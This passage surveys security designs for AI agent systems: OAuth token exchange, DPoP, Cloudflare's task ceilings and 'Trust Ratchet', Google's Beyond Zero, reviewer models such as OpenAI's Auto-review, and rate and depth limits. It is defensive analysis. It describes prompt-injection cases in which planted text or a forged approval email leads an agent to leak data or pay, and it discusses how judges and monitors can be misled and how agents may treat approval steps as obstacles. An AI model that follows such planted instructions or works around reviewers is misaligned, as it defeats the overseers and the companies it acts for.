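OAuth has standards, and many companies already run the servers it needs. An authorisation server issues tokens, which other services accept as permission for a request. The 2020 standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program that has received one token can obtain another to use further down the chain.

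In the restocking example, the purchasing agent would send the authorisation server the token it received from the assistant, and specify the next service it needs to use and the access required. The server would validate the token, apply its own policy and return a new token. In one of the standard's worked examples, the new token lasts one minute.

A macaroon's cryptography prevents a holder from widening its authority, whereas token exchange relies on the server's policy to do this. The standard by Jones and colleagues allows the new token to be narrower than the old one but doesn't require it. Token exchange has the advantage that the server is notified of each hand-off and can refuse it. However, every hand-off needs a call to the server, and using the standard doesn't protect the chain if the server's policy is lax.

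The format of a request can also undermine narrowing. A client that lists several services and several kinds of access in one request is asking for every kind of access at every service. If an agent needs to read the stock database and write to the payment service, a single request for both covers four rights, including writing to the stock database and reading payment records. Two separate requests would give it only the two rights it needs.

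The standard distinguishes between impersonation and delegation as ways for one party to act for another. Under impersonation, the agent is indistinguishable from the user within the limits of the token, so a service receives only the user's name. Under delegation, the token names both the user and the agent acting for them. Delegation is better for agents because it lets an investigator tell a user's mistake from an agent's.

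A delegated token records the agent in a field called "act", short for actor. An exchange can nest the earlier record inside the new one. If a user calls the assistant, which calls the purchasing agent, which calls the payment service, the last token can identify the user, list the purchasing agent as the current actor, and nest the assistant inside that record as an earlier actor.

However, the standard requires a service to base its decision only on the token's main contents and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information. If the assistant has been hijacked, its name in the record may help someone reconstruct the attack, but under the standard the payment service cannot use that name as a reason to refuse the request.

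The standard also sets no rules for building or checking the record over several exchanges. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) propose such rules in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. In the stronger versions of their scheme, each actor signs a statement about its own step, and a running cryptographic record links the statements so that a later participant can check the path. McGuinness (2026) notes a related gap in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, where existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. Both documents are individual drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, and neither is a standard yet. Prasad and colleagues also leave the safety of the message itself out of scope. A perfect record of the path would show that a request came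 through the email agent, but not that the agent was following a stranger's instructions.

### Binding a token to its holder

Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. Macaroons are also bearer tokens unless a restriction ties them to a holder. Copying is a particular worry with agents, because a token that enters the model's text may end up in a log, a memory file or a reply to another agent.

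*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, RFC 9449, 2023) is a standard that makes a copied token useless by itself. The client creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and sends the public one to the authorisation server, which ties the token to it. For each request, the client signs a new proof with its private key. The proof contains the time, a unique identifier, the web address, the type of request (such as reading or submitting) and a fingerprint of the token. A thief who has the token but not the private key cannot produce a valid proof.

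The proof does not cover the body of the request. Two payments to the same address, one for £20 and one for £20,000, could have proofs that differ only in their time and identifier. Fett and colleagues rely on the encrypted connection to prevent tampering in transit. That is reasonable, but some other component then has to check the amount.

DPoP also does not stop an attacker who can get the legitimate client to sign. Fett and colleagues discuss the case of malicious code running inside a web page, which can use the page's key without copying it, and they see no practical defence at this level except keeping such code out. A hijacked agent is in a similar position. The harness may keep the key where the model cannot read it, but the harness will still sign any request it lets through. Defending against hijacking therefore requires limits on the token's authority and checks in the harness,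 in addition to the protection against theft that key-bound tokens provide.

Binding also affects hand-offs. An agent can narrow a bearer macaroon and give it to anybody. A key-bound token works only for the holder of its key, so each agent in a chain needs its own token, usually from a server.

Dantuluri and Sundi assessed nine standards and credential types against eight requirements for agents. They judged the three described here as follows.

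| Requirement | Macaroons | Token exchange | DPoP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority traceable to a person's grant | yes | yes | no |
| Each hand-off can only narrow authority | yes | partly | no |
| Stolen credentials are unusable | partly | no | yes |
| Credentials are short-lived | partly | yes | no |
| Keys change automatically | no | no | no |
| Revocation reaches every enforcement point promptly | partly | no | no |
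| Complete, tamper-evident record | no | partly | no |
| Decisions are made outside the model | yes | no | no |

Dantuluri and Sundi based the table on their reading of the specifications, not on measurements. The last row is debatable; an authorisation server also decides outside the model, and they say that none of the standards requires such enforcement. Still, it seems right that no single column is enough.

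The inventors therefore combined the pieces in a broker, a program that sits between agents and tools. A token represents the authority a person grants. At each hand-off, the broker issues a narrower, short-lived token tied to the receiving agent. Only that agent can delegate it further. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token without consulting a model. Revoking a token also disables every token derived from it. The prototype has about 160 lines of code and took 2.6 microseconds per decision on a laptop, which is fast enough to check every call. It blocked the attacks the inventors tried in their own tests. However, they define a confused deputy as one that misuses authority it really has, and the broker can reduce that authority but can't recognise misuse within it.

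### How much protection a short lifetime gives

Time-bound access ends at a set time or when the task ends. If a thief is equally likely to steal a credential at any moment in its life, on average half that life remains after the theft. The thief could then misuse a 90-day key for an average of 45 days, but a ten-minute token for only five minutes, which is shorter by a factor of nearly 13,000.

Even in five minutes, an agent that makes 20 calls a second can make 6,000 calls, which may be enough to copy a customer database. A one-minute token would reduce the average to 600 calls, and a two-second token would reduce it to 20. Birgisson and colleagues say macaroons can be efficient enough to last only seconds, but the agent would then need a new one constantly, and its work would stop whenever the issuing service did. Limiting the number of calls addresses the problem more directly.

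The calculation also assumes that the thief has a copy of the token but cannot renew it. An attacker who controls the agent can wait for the harness to renew the token, so a ten-minute token that renews automatically all day gives that attacker access all day. The whole task therefore needs a final expiry time, and each renewal should include a check that the task still has the same authority. Silverlock's design includes both rules.

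Even so, expiry, unlike revocation, does not depend on anyone noticing the theft. Copies of credentials stay in logs, memory and configuration files long after the work has finished, but a ten-minute token is useless to an attacker who finds it in last month's logs.

### Revoking authority and stopping agents

When somebody notices an attack, they need to cut off the compromised agent and every agent it has passed authority to. Token exchange makes this harder. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that doesn't closely link the old token to the new one. A system may revoke later tokens when an earlier one is revoked, but the standard doesn't require this.

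Suppose every token lasts ten minutes. At 9:59, the purchasing agent exchanges the assistant's token for one of its own. The company discovers an attack and revokes the assistant's token at 10:00, but the purchasing agent's token works until 10:09. At 10:08, the purchasing agent exchanges it for a token for the supplier's agent, which works until 10:18. If the server allows n exchanges after the revocation, access can continue for nearly 10(n + 1) minutes after the revocation. Requiring each new token to expire no later than its parent would end all access by 10:09 at the latest. To end access at 10:00, the server would have to record which tokens came from which and tell every service to reject those derived from the assistant's token.

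Macaroons are simpler to revoke because all the versions derived from one original share its identifier. If the payment service deletes the key for that identifier, the assistant's version and every narrower one stop working at once. This sometimes revokes more than necessary, for example if only the supplier's branch is compromised.

For finer control, Birgisson and colleagues provide restrictions that another service has to satisfy. The purchasing agent could add a rule that every payment must come with a proof, issued by a separate service within the last ten seconds, that order 4417 is still open. Once that service stops issuing proofs, the supplier's agent and anyone further along lose access within about ten seconds, and none of them can remove the rule. Legitimate payments also stop if the service fails.

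Stopping an agent does not revoke its credentials, or vice versa. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for companies, treats the two as separate operations. If an operator shuts down the purchasing agent, the supplier's agent may still have a valid token. If the operator revokes the tokens instead, a payment the bank has already accepted will still go through, and an agent will continue with any step that needs no further permission. If a credential service stops issuing tokens, existing ones still work until they expire or somebody revokes them.

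OpenAI therefore advises companies to practise both operations and to check afterwards that delegated work has ended. This check may be the hardest part when call chains are unplanned, because the operator must first find out which agents received authority.

### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

The Agent Access Model combines most of these ideas and organises them around the task. Silverlock uses "agent" to mean a single run of a single task, so the same job run the next night counts as a new agent with new credentials. All the work in a run, including delegated work, has the same overall limits.

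The process starts with a template for each kind of task. A template might allow a reconciliation job to read three tables and post to one channel. Somebody has to write it, but a job that runs every night for a year needs one template, not 365 sets of permissions. When a run begins, the system works out its ceiling:

ceiling = template ∩ authority of the person or system starting the task ∩ authority of the agent service

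It then removes anything that the owners of the data or the organisation's own rules forbid. If the template names three tables but the person who starts the task can read only two, the agent gets two. The agent can ask for less than its ceiling but never for more. Even human approval cannot raise the ceiling during a run, so broader access requires a new task.

The system then issues a credential that expires no later than the task and is tied to a key that the harness holds and never passes to the model. This prevents theft through the model's output, but the enforcement points must still limit what the harness will do on the model's behalf.

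Requests are checked in two places, the harness and the network boundary. In the harness, code finalizes the complete request, including its arguments and recipient, checks it against the authority ceiling, and then sends exactly that request. This covers the amounts and other details that a DPoP proof leaves out. At the network boundary, separate rules limit which outside addresses the agent's software can reach, including through any programs it starts. If a hijacked agent exploits a bug in the harness, the network rules should still block the connection. If somebody misconfigures the network, the agent still gets no new tools. But both checks depend on the same record of the task's policy and current limits, so both have to refuse requests when that record is unavailable, or the second check adds little.

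The most distinctive part of Silverlock's design is the "Trust Ratchet", which removes capabilities during a run. A macaroon loses authority as it passes from agent to agent. With the ratchet, the whole run also loses authority depending on what it has read. Someone decides in advance which events trigger a loss, typically reading protected data, and which capabilities the agent should lose after each.

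When protected data arrives, the harness first withholds it from the model, because a model that has both the data and an open route to the outside can send it out very quickly. The system then records the new limits, the harness cancels or finishes old work, and the network closes connections that are no longer allowed. The harness releases the data only after every enforcement point confirms that it is using the new limits. The model cannot regain the capabilities it lost during the run. A new task may have them, but if it receives the protected data, it starts with the corresponding restrictions.

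#### The reconciliation example

Silverlock illustrates this with a finance team's nightly job. The agent fetches a settlement report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the team's channel. Its ceiling lasts ten minutes and contains the processor's report service, the two ledgers, an operation for opening a support case with the processor, and one fixed kind of message to that channel.

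The agent requests the report. The organisation has classed the report as protected, so the harness holds it while the system removes the agent's access to the processor and the support operation. The agent then receives the report and reads the ledgers. One ledger entry contains planted text telling the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. The model follows the instruction, but the harness blocks the support request, and the network would block a direct connection to the same address.

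The attacker cannot use the finance message either. A trusted program checks and stores the agent's result, then gives the agent a reference to it. The posting tool accepts only that reference. The stored result has a size limit and can contain a status and some totals, but no free text. In the experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a planted instruction passed from one agent to the next inside a free-text summary, which this format does not allow.

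The example is persuasive about the design's defence against leaks, which works even though the model does exactly what the attacker asks. It is less convincing as a picture of normal work. The support operation is meant for "defined exceptions", but an agent would normally discover an exception by comparing the report with the ledgers. By then it has lost the operation, so somebody has to authorise a second task, with suitably restricted data, to open a legitimate case. The agent also loses the processor's report service as soon as the first protected response arrives, so a report delivered in two parts would need special handling. Silverlock accepts that broad rules will also block harmless actions, and proposes using a log of refusals to improve later templates.

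The design also protects secrecy better than accuracy. The planted text could have told the agent to report that the ledgers matched when they didn't. The false status and totals would fit the permitted format and go to the permitted channel, so the trusted program would have to recompute the totals to catch the error. Similarly, if an agent's job is to pay suppliers, a false invoice may lead it to make a payment within its ceiling, without any protected data leaving the company.

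Silverlock names three ways data could still escape. An attacker may already control an approved destination. The permitted output may be too broad. For example, three 12-digit totals have room for two 16-digit card numbers. Or the agent may find a route that neither the harness nor the network controls. Remote tools make the last a practical concern, because a remote MCP server has its own connections and the company's checks end when the request reaches it. Silverlock also says he doesn't know how to serve several people with different permissions through one agent, and he limits the model to tasks with a single authority fixed at the start.

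The Agent Access Model is a proposed architecture, and Silverlock reports no trial of it. Standards exist for some of its parts, including token exchange and DPoP, but not for the task templates or the ratchet. He suggests that a company start with one limited agent, replace its permanent key with a credential for each task, and put its tools and network traffic behind checks. That first step seems useful even if the company never builds the rest.

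### What OpenAI's guide shares with it

OpenAI's guide recommends much of the same structure. A task begins with a token that identifies the agent's software and the person or system that started the work. The harness exchanges this token for narrower, short-lived credentials, each for a particular resource and action. The credentials stay out of the model's text, and code outside the model enforces the limits, preferably close to the resource being protected. A payment service, for example, should enforce the payment limit itself.

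The guide measures exposure by the worst effect an agent can complete before a person or another system has to make an independent decision. A coding agent might read a hostile instruction to install an unapproved component and disable a security test. If the agent can only propose changes, and the repository's own rules block unsafe ones, the attack may waste some time but will not reach the company's customers. The same agent with permission to publish its changes would be much more dangerous, even if its model were no easier to fool.

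OpenAI is more flexible than Silverlock about tasks that need to go beyond their original limits. It recommends pausing the work and asking for a new policy decision or approval, preferably for a limited time, whereas Silverlock would require a new task. His rule is easier to audit and gives a hijacked agent no chance to persuade someone to extend its authority. OpenAI's rule is more convenient for a user whose task turns out to need one more file, and OpenAI warns that obstructive controls can push people towards systems with fewer safeguards.

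One of OpenAI's examples also shows where a short list of permissions can fail. An invoice agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor is on the approved list and the price is within the payment limit, but renewal would commit the company to a new contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. A credential that restricts only the vendor and the amount would allow the payment. A stricter one could require an approved invoice number, provided that somebody thought of this case beforehand. Otherwise, something has to detect, when the request arrives, that the payment would also commit the company to a contract.

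## The view that each action should be judged in context as it happens

In OpenAI's subscription example, the renewal was within the invoice agent's permissions but outside its task. A permission covers a kind of operation, such as paying a vendor, which may suit one task but not another. Listing every useful action beforehand is difficult because people often use agents to avoid working out the steps themselves. A list short enough to be safe will therefore block some useful work, and adding to it will allow some harmful actions. The alternative is to decide on each action when the agent proposes it, using what is known by then about the request, the data and the work so far.

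In its guidance on securing agents, Google argues that the restrictions used in ordinary software take too little account of context for versatile agents. It also rejects relying on a model's judgement alone, because attackers can still manipulate models. The main proposals for judging actions in context therefore keep some fixed rules, but differ in how much they leave to the model.

### Google's Beyond Zero

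*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes a successor to BeyondCorp, the zero-trust model that Google published in 2014. BeyondCorp checks a person's identity and device before letting them into an application, regardless of their network location. Valente and Zalewski think the application is now too large a unit to trust. One document store may contain both a lunch rota and the company's acquisition plans, and an agent can search all of it far faster than a person could. Agents also often receive all their user's permissions, which may already exceed what the user's job requires.

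Beyond Zero decides whether to allow each operation on each resource, such as reading one document or exporting one table. The same policy applies whether the request comes through a web page, a programming interface or MCP, so an agent cannot escape a rule by taking another route to the data.

AI models do much of the work before a request arrives, because a slow check would hold up every action. They read personnel records, project assignments, past access and the documents themselves, and turn them into stored facts, such as that an employee works only for customers A, B and C, or that a file is highly confidential. Logs add recent behaviour, which for agents includes their prompts, plans and tool calls.

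When a request arrives, a fast check compares these facts with the company's policies and returns a verdict of allow, deny or challenge. A slower analysis looks at actions before and after the request. It might detect, for instance, that someone has opened 500% more files than their colleagues. Its findings are stored as facts that affect later decisions, including those in other applications.

Valente and Zalewski call the fixed policies the "floor". These are baseline security and compliance rules that a company can verify in advance. The AI reasoning, or "ceiling", adds obstacles when an action looks unusual or risky. In principle, an error in the reasoning leaves the baseline intact. But some fixed rules depend on facts that a model produced. A rule for highly confidential files does not protect one that the model has labelled as routine. Valente and Zalewski also envisage using the reasoning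 to drop some checks, such as touching a security key, when the risk seems low. If the reasoning underestimated the risk, the user would lose that protection.

The main example is SalesGenie, an internal agent with permission to read sales reports, which tries to query a company-wide strategy document. BeyondCorp allows this because the agent and the person who prompted it both have valid credentials and access to sales reports. Beyond Zero also considers that the person works only on financial services accounts in the Northeast and has recently tried to open other unrelated material. The document is highly confidential, and usually only the strategy and finance teams use it. A policy requires a matching work assignment for such data, which this person lacks.

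The system therefore issues two challenges. The person must confirm that they intended the agent's action, and then get approval from the team that owns the data. A fixed rule stops the agent here, and AI mainly supplies the information that the rule needs.

A challenge gathers more information before the system grants access. The user may have to give a written reason, touch a security key, get a manager's approval or take a selfie. Containment, which is more severe and lasts longer, withdraws some or all of a person's access. If SalesGenie's user fails the challenges and the slower analysis finds signs of data theft, the system contains the user. Passing a challenge lifts some containments, but others last until the security team has interviewed the person and their manager. Valente and Zalewski expect the system to make nearly all containment decisions without human review, so a false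 alarm could stop somebody's work for a long time. Most of their challenges also need a person to respond, which is a problem when the fourth agent in a chain is working overnight.

Google has published little evidence of how well this works. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) reports that early internal prototypes and deployments detect access abuse and protect intellectual property better, but gives no figures for these improvements. The numbers in the original paper concern load, and they are hard to reconcile. It says Google's older infrastructure is straining to authorise tens of millions of actions per second, but that the new architecture handles thousands of decisions per second.

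InfoQ's *Beyond Zero* quotes Valente's claim that Google's internal system was long ahead of what other companies had. It also quotes Kane Narraway, a security manager at Canva, who calls the paper "aspirational" and notes that Google has not built all the components. Valente and Narraway may both be right about different parts of the system. Adkins and Ramamoorthy promise further papers with implementation data, which outsiders will need to judge the system's error rate or cost.

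### Guardian agents

Some companies already sell or use a simpler form of contextual judgement, in which one model checks the actions of another. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) calls these systems guardian agents and divides them into reviewers, which check what an AI produces, monitors, which track actions for later follow-up, and protectors, which can change or block actions as they happen. Protectors are the closest to an enforcement point. A monitor that flags a payment after the bank has accepted it may help an investigator but does not stop the payment.

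A fixed rule compares parts of a request with set values, such as a list of vendors or a maximum amount. It always gives the same answer for the same values, and an engineer can test it thoroughly. A guardian agent is usually a language model that receives a written policy, some history and the proposed action, and returns a verdict or a score. Its policy can include "do not commit the company to new obligations" without listing every form an obligation might take. But a change of wording may change the verdict, and nobody can test every wording.

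A guardian also needs enough history to recognise a gradual attack. The test bed *ORBIT* (2026) includes a guardian that keeps a separate log for each agent. On every turn, a model takes that log and the agent's new message or tool call and returns a suspicion score, which the system compares with a threshold. This could help against an attack like Unit 42's, which extracted private information through a series of harmless-looking questions. But because each log covers one agent, the guardian might miss a plan divided among several.

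Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does most of its work in a sandbox and previously had to ask the user before taking many actions outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how a second Codex agent can now review and answer those requests. The reviewer sees the user's messages, relevant tool calls and their results, and the proposed action, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. If the reviewer denies the action, the main agent receives the reason and an instruction not to work around the refusal, but to find a safer approach or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the turn.

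Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain why a separate agent does the reviewing. The main agent's training rewards finishing the task, so it may treat an approval step as one more obstacle. They illustrate the results with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
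| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex asked the user | 3 |

Under the old arrangement, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. The drop shows that the reviewer is convenient, but it is little evidence of safety, since a reviewer that approved everything would not have interrupted anyone.

The safety argument depends partly on how people behave without such a reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who face constant requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a programmer can write. Silverlock makes the same complaint about Windows confirmation prompts, which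 appeared so often that users clicked without reading. A fallible model may well do better than an inattentive person. Anthropic made its own reviewing model the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

### The subscription renewal under each approach

Suppose a finance manager tells the invoice agent to process this month's invoices and gives it a credential for payments of up to £1,000 to approved vendors. The document-signing subscription will lapse tonight, and renewing it costs £600. A fixed check on the vendor and amount would allow the renewal. Requiring an approved invoice number would stop it, but would also block an advance payment the manager had specifically requested.

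A contextual check would compare the renewal with the manager's request. Google Cloud sells one that examines each tool call an agent's model proposes. UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* credits the design to Eugene Bagdasarian and Lillian Tsai. Each call must match the user's intent and comply with rules that administrators write in plain English. One sample rule from Google Cloud forbids automatic refunds above $75. A company could write "do not start, renew or extend a contract unless the user has asked for it". If the check applied that rule correctly, a gateway would remove the payment call before it reached the agent's harness, and the agent would receive a reason to pass on to the manager.

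Beyond Zero could instead issue a challenge and let the manager decide. This would probably be most useful, because the manager may well want the subscription and not know that it is about to lapse.

The judge could also wrongly approve the renewal. The agent needs the signing service to process invoices, so renewing it arguably serves the manager's request, and the agent would probably say so in its messages. Auto-review correctly denied 90.3% of overeager actions in OpenAI's synthetic tests, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. The renewal is subtler than many of those cases. Auto-review also would not examine the payment if the company had already allowed the payment tool to run without approval.

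### When a judge reads what the agent reads

Now suppose the agent also reads an email, apparently from the vendor, saying that the finance director has approved the renewal. The email is false, but the agent believes it and proposes the payment. A judge that reads the same email also finds what looks like an approval. The main objection to contextual judgement, as Silverlock puts it, is that an attacker can shape a system's estimate of intent "through the same text" that misleads the agent. This objection has some support in practice, since people and automated systems testing Auto-review found cases where they could mislead it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees.

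One answer is to keep the text from the judge. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that can veto the browser agent's actions. It receives only a description of each proposed action and no unfiltered web content. Anthropic's classifier likewise does not receive tool results, according to The Decoder. If an agent instructed to process invoices proposed renewing a subscription, such a judge would review the proposal without seeing the false approval. However, it would also miss a genuine approval if the director had sent one by email. OpenAI instead gives its reviewer relevant tool results, which provide more context but also expose it to more hostile text.

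An attacker can still influence a judge that is not shown web pages or emails. A hijacked agent chooses the action and fills in its details, so those details may carry some of the attacker's wording to the judge. Parker claims only that the web cannot poison the critic "directly".

Call chains make it harder to determine whose intent the judge should check. In the experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the notification agent received planted text inside a request from the orchestrator and treated all of it as its user's instructions. A judge comparing the resulting email with that request would have found a match. To detect the planted text, it would have needed the person's original request, delivered separately from anything the agents wrote. Valente and Zalewski call for an industry standard that would label each request with the agent, the controlling user and the task, which would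 solve part of the problem.

The other answer is that the judge works inside fixed limits. Google Cloud presents its product as an addition to access controls and rate limits that cannot override them. If a judge can only veto actions that the fixed rules already permit, an attacker who fools it can do no more than they could without a judge. The limits would still block a £50,000 payment, though not the £600 one, which was within them.

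The argument is weaker when the judge can also allow actions that would otherwise be blocked. OpenAI calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", which is accurate for the settings. But the reviewer approves actions outside the sandbox in place of a person, so an attacker who fools it can take an action the sandbox would have blocked. Chrome's critic vetoes actions, but a variant of it also decides whether the agent may visit a new site. Parker adds some checks that don't depend on a model's judgement, including a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, that the agent cannot visit until the user confirms.

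Silverlock writes that Cloudflare's Agent Access Model and Beyond Zero "fit together", with his model limiting the set of actions that Google's reasoning engine has to evaluate. Valente and Zalewski describe a "bubble" of access that grows and shrinks with the work, whereas Silverlock's ceiling cannot rise during a task. The two models seem compatible as long as the bubble stays below the ceiling. If the template for processing invoices excluded new contracts, the manager could not authorise the renewal by answering a challenge and would have to start a separate task for it.

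## The view that the network needs limits on rate, depth and reach

The first two approaches decide whether a particular action may go ahead, so they depend on someone writing the right rule beforehand or a judge reading the situation correctly when the request arrives. With 109,601 possible routes between one pair of agents in a group of ten, some mistakes will get through. Supporters of the third view accept this and try to limit how quickly, deeply and widely any failure can spread, including failures nobody has anticipated.

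A counter doesn't need to understand what agents write to one another, so an attacker cannot persuade it of anything. It also works at machine speed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an attack spreading quickly across several agents can outrun a manual response, although experiments have also found points where a defender can stop one. A limit on the whole network also covers harm that no single agent's record would reveal. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that individually safe agents can combine into an unsafe system.

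### Token buckets

Throttling caps the number of calls, messages or new agents in a given time. The standard tool is the token bucket, which engineers have long used on network traffic. The bucket holds at most b tokens and gains r tokens a second, and any overflow is lost. Each call uses one token. When the bucket is empty, the enforcement point can delay the call, refuse it, or mark it and let it through, according to the textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*.

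An agent that starts with a full bucket has b tokens and receives at most rT more over a time T. It can therefore make at most

b + rT calls.

With b = 10 and r = 1 per second, an agent can make at most 10 + 300 = 310 calls in five minutes. Without the limit, an agent making 20 calls a second would make 6,000. The bucket stores ten tokens because legitimate work comes in bursts. An agent that has been idle can open ten files at once, whereas a plain limit of one call per second would make it wait between them.

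The same bucket still allows 86,410 calls in a day. A second bucket, from which every call must also take a token, can lower that total. If it holds 500 tokens and gains 50 an hour, the agent can still make 310 calls in a busy five minutes but no more than 1,700 in a day.

### Why a limit on each agent is not enough

Suppose every agent may start three others, and those may start three each, down to five levels below the first. The number of agents is

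1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364.

If each of the 364 agents has its own bucket, together they can make up to 364 × 310 = 112,840 calls in five minutes. Reaching that maximum would require them all to start at once with full buckets. The total could be 364 times what the designer probably intended, even though every agent kept to its limit.

The remedy is one budget for the whole task. All 364 agents could draw on a single bucket, or each parent could give its children part of its own allowance. A parent with ten tokens and a refill rate of one per second might give each of three children two tokens and 0.2 per second, keeping four tokens and 0.4 per second. The totals stay at ten tokens and one per second however many times the children divide their shares, so the limit for the whole tree is still 310 calls. The parent's allowance has to shrink by the amount it gives away, because if every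 new child began with a full bucket, an agent could get more tokens by starting children.

This makes the throttling inherent, meaning that the interaction itself carries the limit wherever it goes, even where it bypasses a gateway.

A macaroon doesn't enforce such limits by itself, because an agent can copy one marked "at most ten payments" to three others, and each copy may appear valid for ten payments. Some component outside the model must keep count. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime called EdgeCitadel that does this. It organises agents as a tree, gives each branch a quota and a deadline, and has a program on every host computer end any task that exceeds them.

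Both ways of sharing have drawbacks. When the parent divides the budget, an agent that finishes early leaves its share unused while another waits. A single shared bucket avoids that waste, but every call has to access it, and one hijacked branch can drain it and stop the uncompromised ones.

### Caps on depth and fan-out

A request can also carry a counter that each agent reduces by one before passing it on, so that the chain ends when the counter reaches zero. Internet telephony has used such a counter for years, and its history shows that a depth cap also needs a cap on fan-out, the number of others that each participant may call.

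The Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) sets up internet phone calls. A SIP server can "fork" a request by sending copies to several addresses. Each request carries a hop counter, with a recommended starting value of 70. *Addressing an Amplification Vulnerability in Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Forking Proxies* (Sparks, Lawrence and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack with two servers and four accounts, where each account forwards to both accounts on the other server. The number of requests doubles at every hop. By the time the counters reach zero, one call has produced 2⁷¹ − 1 requests, or about 2.4 × 10²¹.

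Engineers saw this happen at a testing event. Their servers limited the counter to 20, yet a handful of messages caused the servers to flood one another with traffic for hours. At that pace, the traffic would have taken almost ten days to finish. Some servers restarted during the test and resumed flooding the others.

Sparks and colleagues first required any server that forks a request to check whether the request has already passed through it in the same form. This cuts the four-account attack to 14 messages. But ten accounts that each forward to all ten can still generate 9,864,100 requests, because a request can take so many paths before it repeats. Sparks and colleagues therefore added a second number to each request, Max-Breadth, which limits how many branches are active at the same time. This spreads the requests over a long period, giving operators a better chance to notice and step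 in, but it does not limit the total.

The table shows how many agents a task can create if each may start a fixed number of others.

| Each agent may start | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 others | 7 | 15 | 63 |
| 3 others | 13 | 40 | 364 |
| 10 others | 111 | 1,111 | 111,111 |

Modest caps on depth and fan-out keep the total number of agents low. The fan-out cap has to count every agent that a given agent starts during the task, including those already closed. Otherwise, an agent limited to three could start three, close them and start three more.

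*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) cites the CORBA attack as an example of recursive blocking. The attack uses harmless-looking instructions to make agents pass unproductive messages around until they stop doing useful work. A depth cap would end this if all the messages belonged to one request, but not if each message started a new request with a fresh counter. Files create the same problem, because an agent that reads a note left by another agent starts its own chain at depth zero.

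### Lists of who may call whom

Rate and depth limits leave every agent reachable, while a list of permitted calls reduces reach directly. If a company splits its ten agents into two teams of five with no path between them, a compromise in one team can affect at most five agents. Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security*, treat who may speak to whom as a separate layer of security, because one compromised interaction can spread along a chain of delegation even when each agent is well protected. At ServiceNow, such a list could have kept the agent that read tickets away from the one that edited records.

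The drawback is that agents can no longer call any useful helper they find, and that ability is much of the reason for letting them search. A company might compromise by allowing free discovery within a team and routing all traffic between teams through a gateway that accepts only fixed formats.

The list also has to match what the network permits. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, searched 14 publicly documented agent-testing set-ups for ways that supposedly separate runs could communicate. In one set-up, the default settings put two containers on the same network. The researchers started a small service in the first container and read three fresh messages from it in the second, with no shared folder. Turning off the second container's network blocked the transfer, and another tool that gave each run its own network blocked a similar attempt.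 The researchers supplied the address, so the test shows that the path existed but gives little evidence about whether an agent would find it.

### The virus throttle

The best-tested precedent for throttling comes from Hewlett-Packard's laboratories in Bristol, where Williamson observed in *Throttling Viruses* (2002) that an infected computer tries to contact as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can. A healthy computer makes new contacts more slowly and mostly returns to machines it has used recently. Limiting only the rate of new contacts should therefore slow a virus while barely affecting ordinary work.

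Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built the device and tried it on real worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. It works as follows:

1. The throttle remembers the last five machines that the computer contacted and lets connections to them through at once.
2. It puts a connection to any other machine in a queue, unless there is a free place among the five.
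3. Once a second, it releases the connection at the front of the queue.
4. If the queue reaches 100, it blocks all new connections.

The throttle stopped a computer infected with the Nimda worm in a quarter of a second, after one connection had got out. It took 5.44 seconds to stop a test worm that tried 20 connections a second, and five got out in that time. The queue gains 20 connections a second and loses one, so it should reach 100 in about 5.3 seconds. If a worm tried two connections a second, the queue would take 100 seconds to reach that length, and at one a second it would never fill.

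Delaying connections disrupts users less than refusing them, since a user whose computer makes an unusual burst of new contacts may notice only a short wait. Users in the early trials did not complain, and none of the legitimate traffic that the team replayed through a simulator triggered the cut-off.

The throttle protects other computers from a worm but does not keep the worm out of the computer on which it runs, so its value depends on how many others have installed it. On a network of 16 machines with no throttles, Nimda infected all of them in just over 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines made little difference to that time. With throttles on three quarters, the worm reached about half the machines in the same period and had not reached all of them after 70 minutes. With throttles on every machine, it did not spread at all. Worm traffic fell even when fewer machines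 had throttles, by about a quarter when a quarter of them did.

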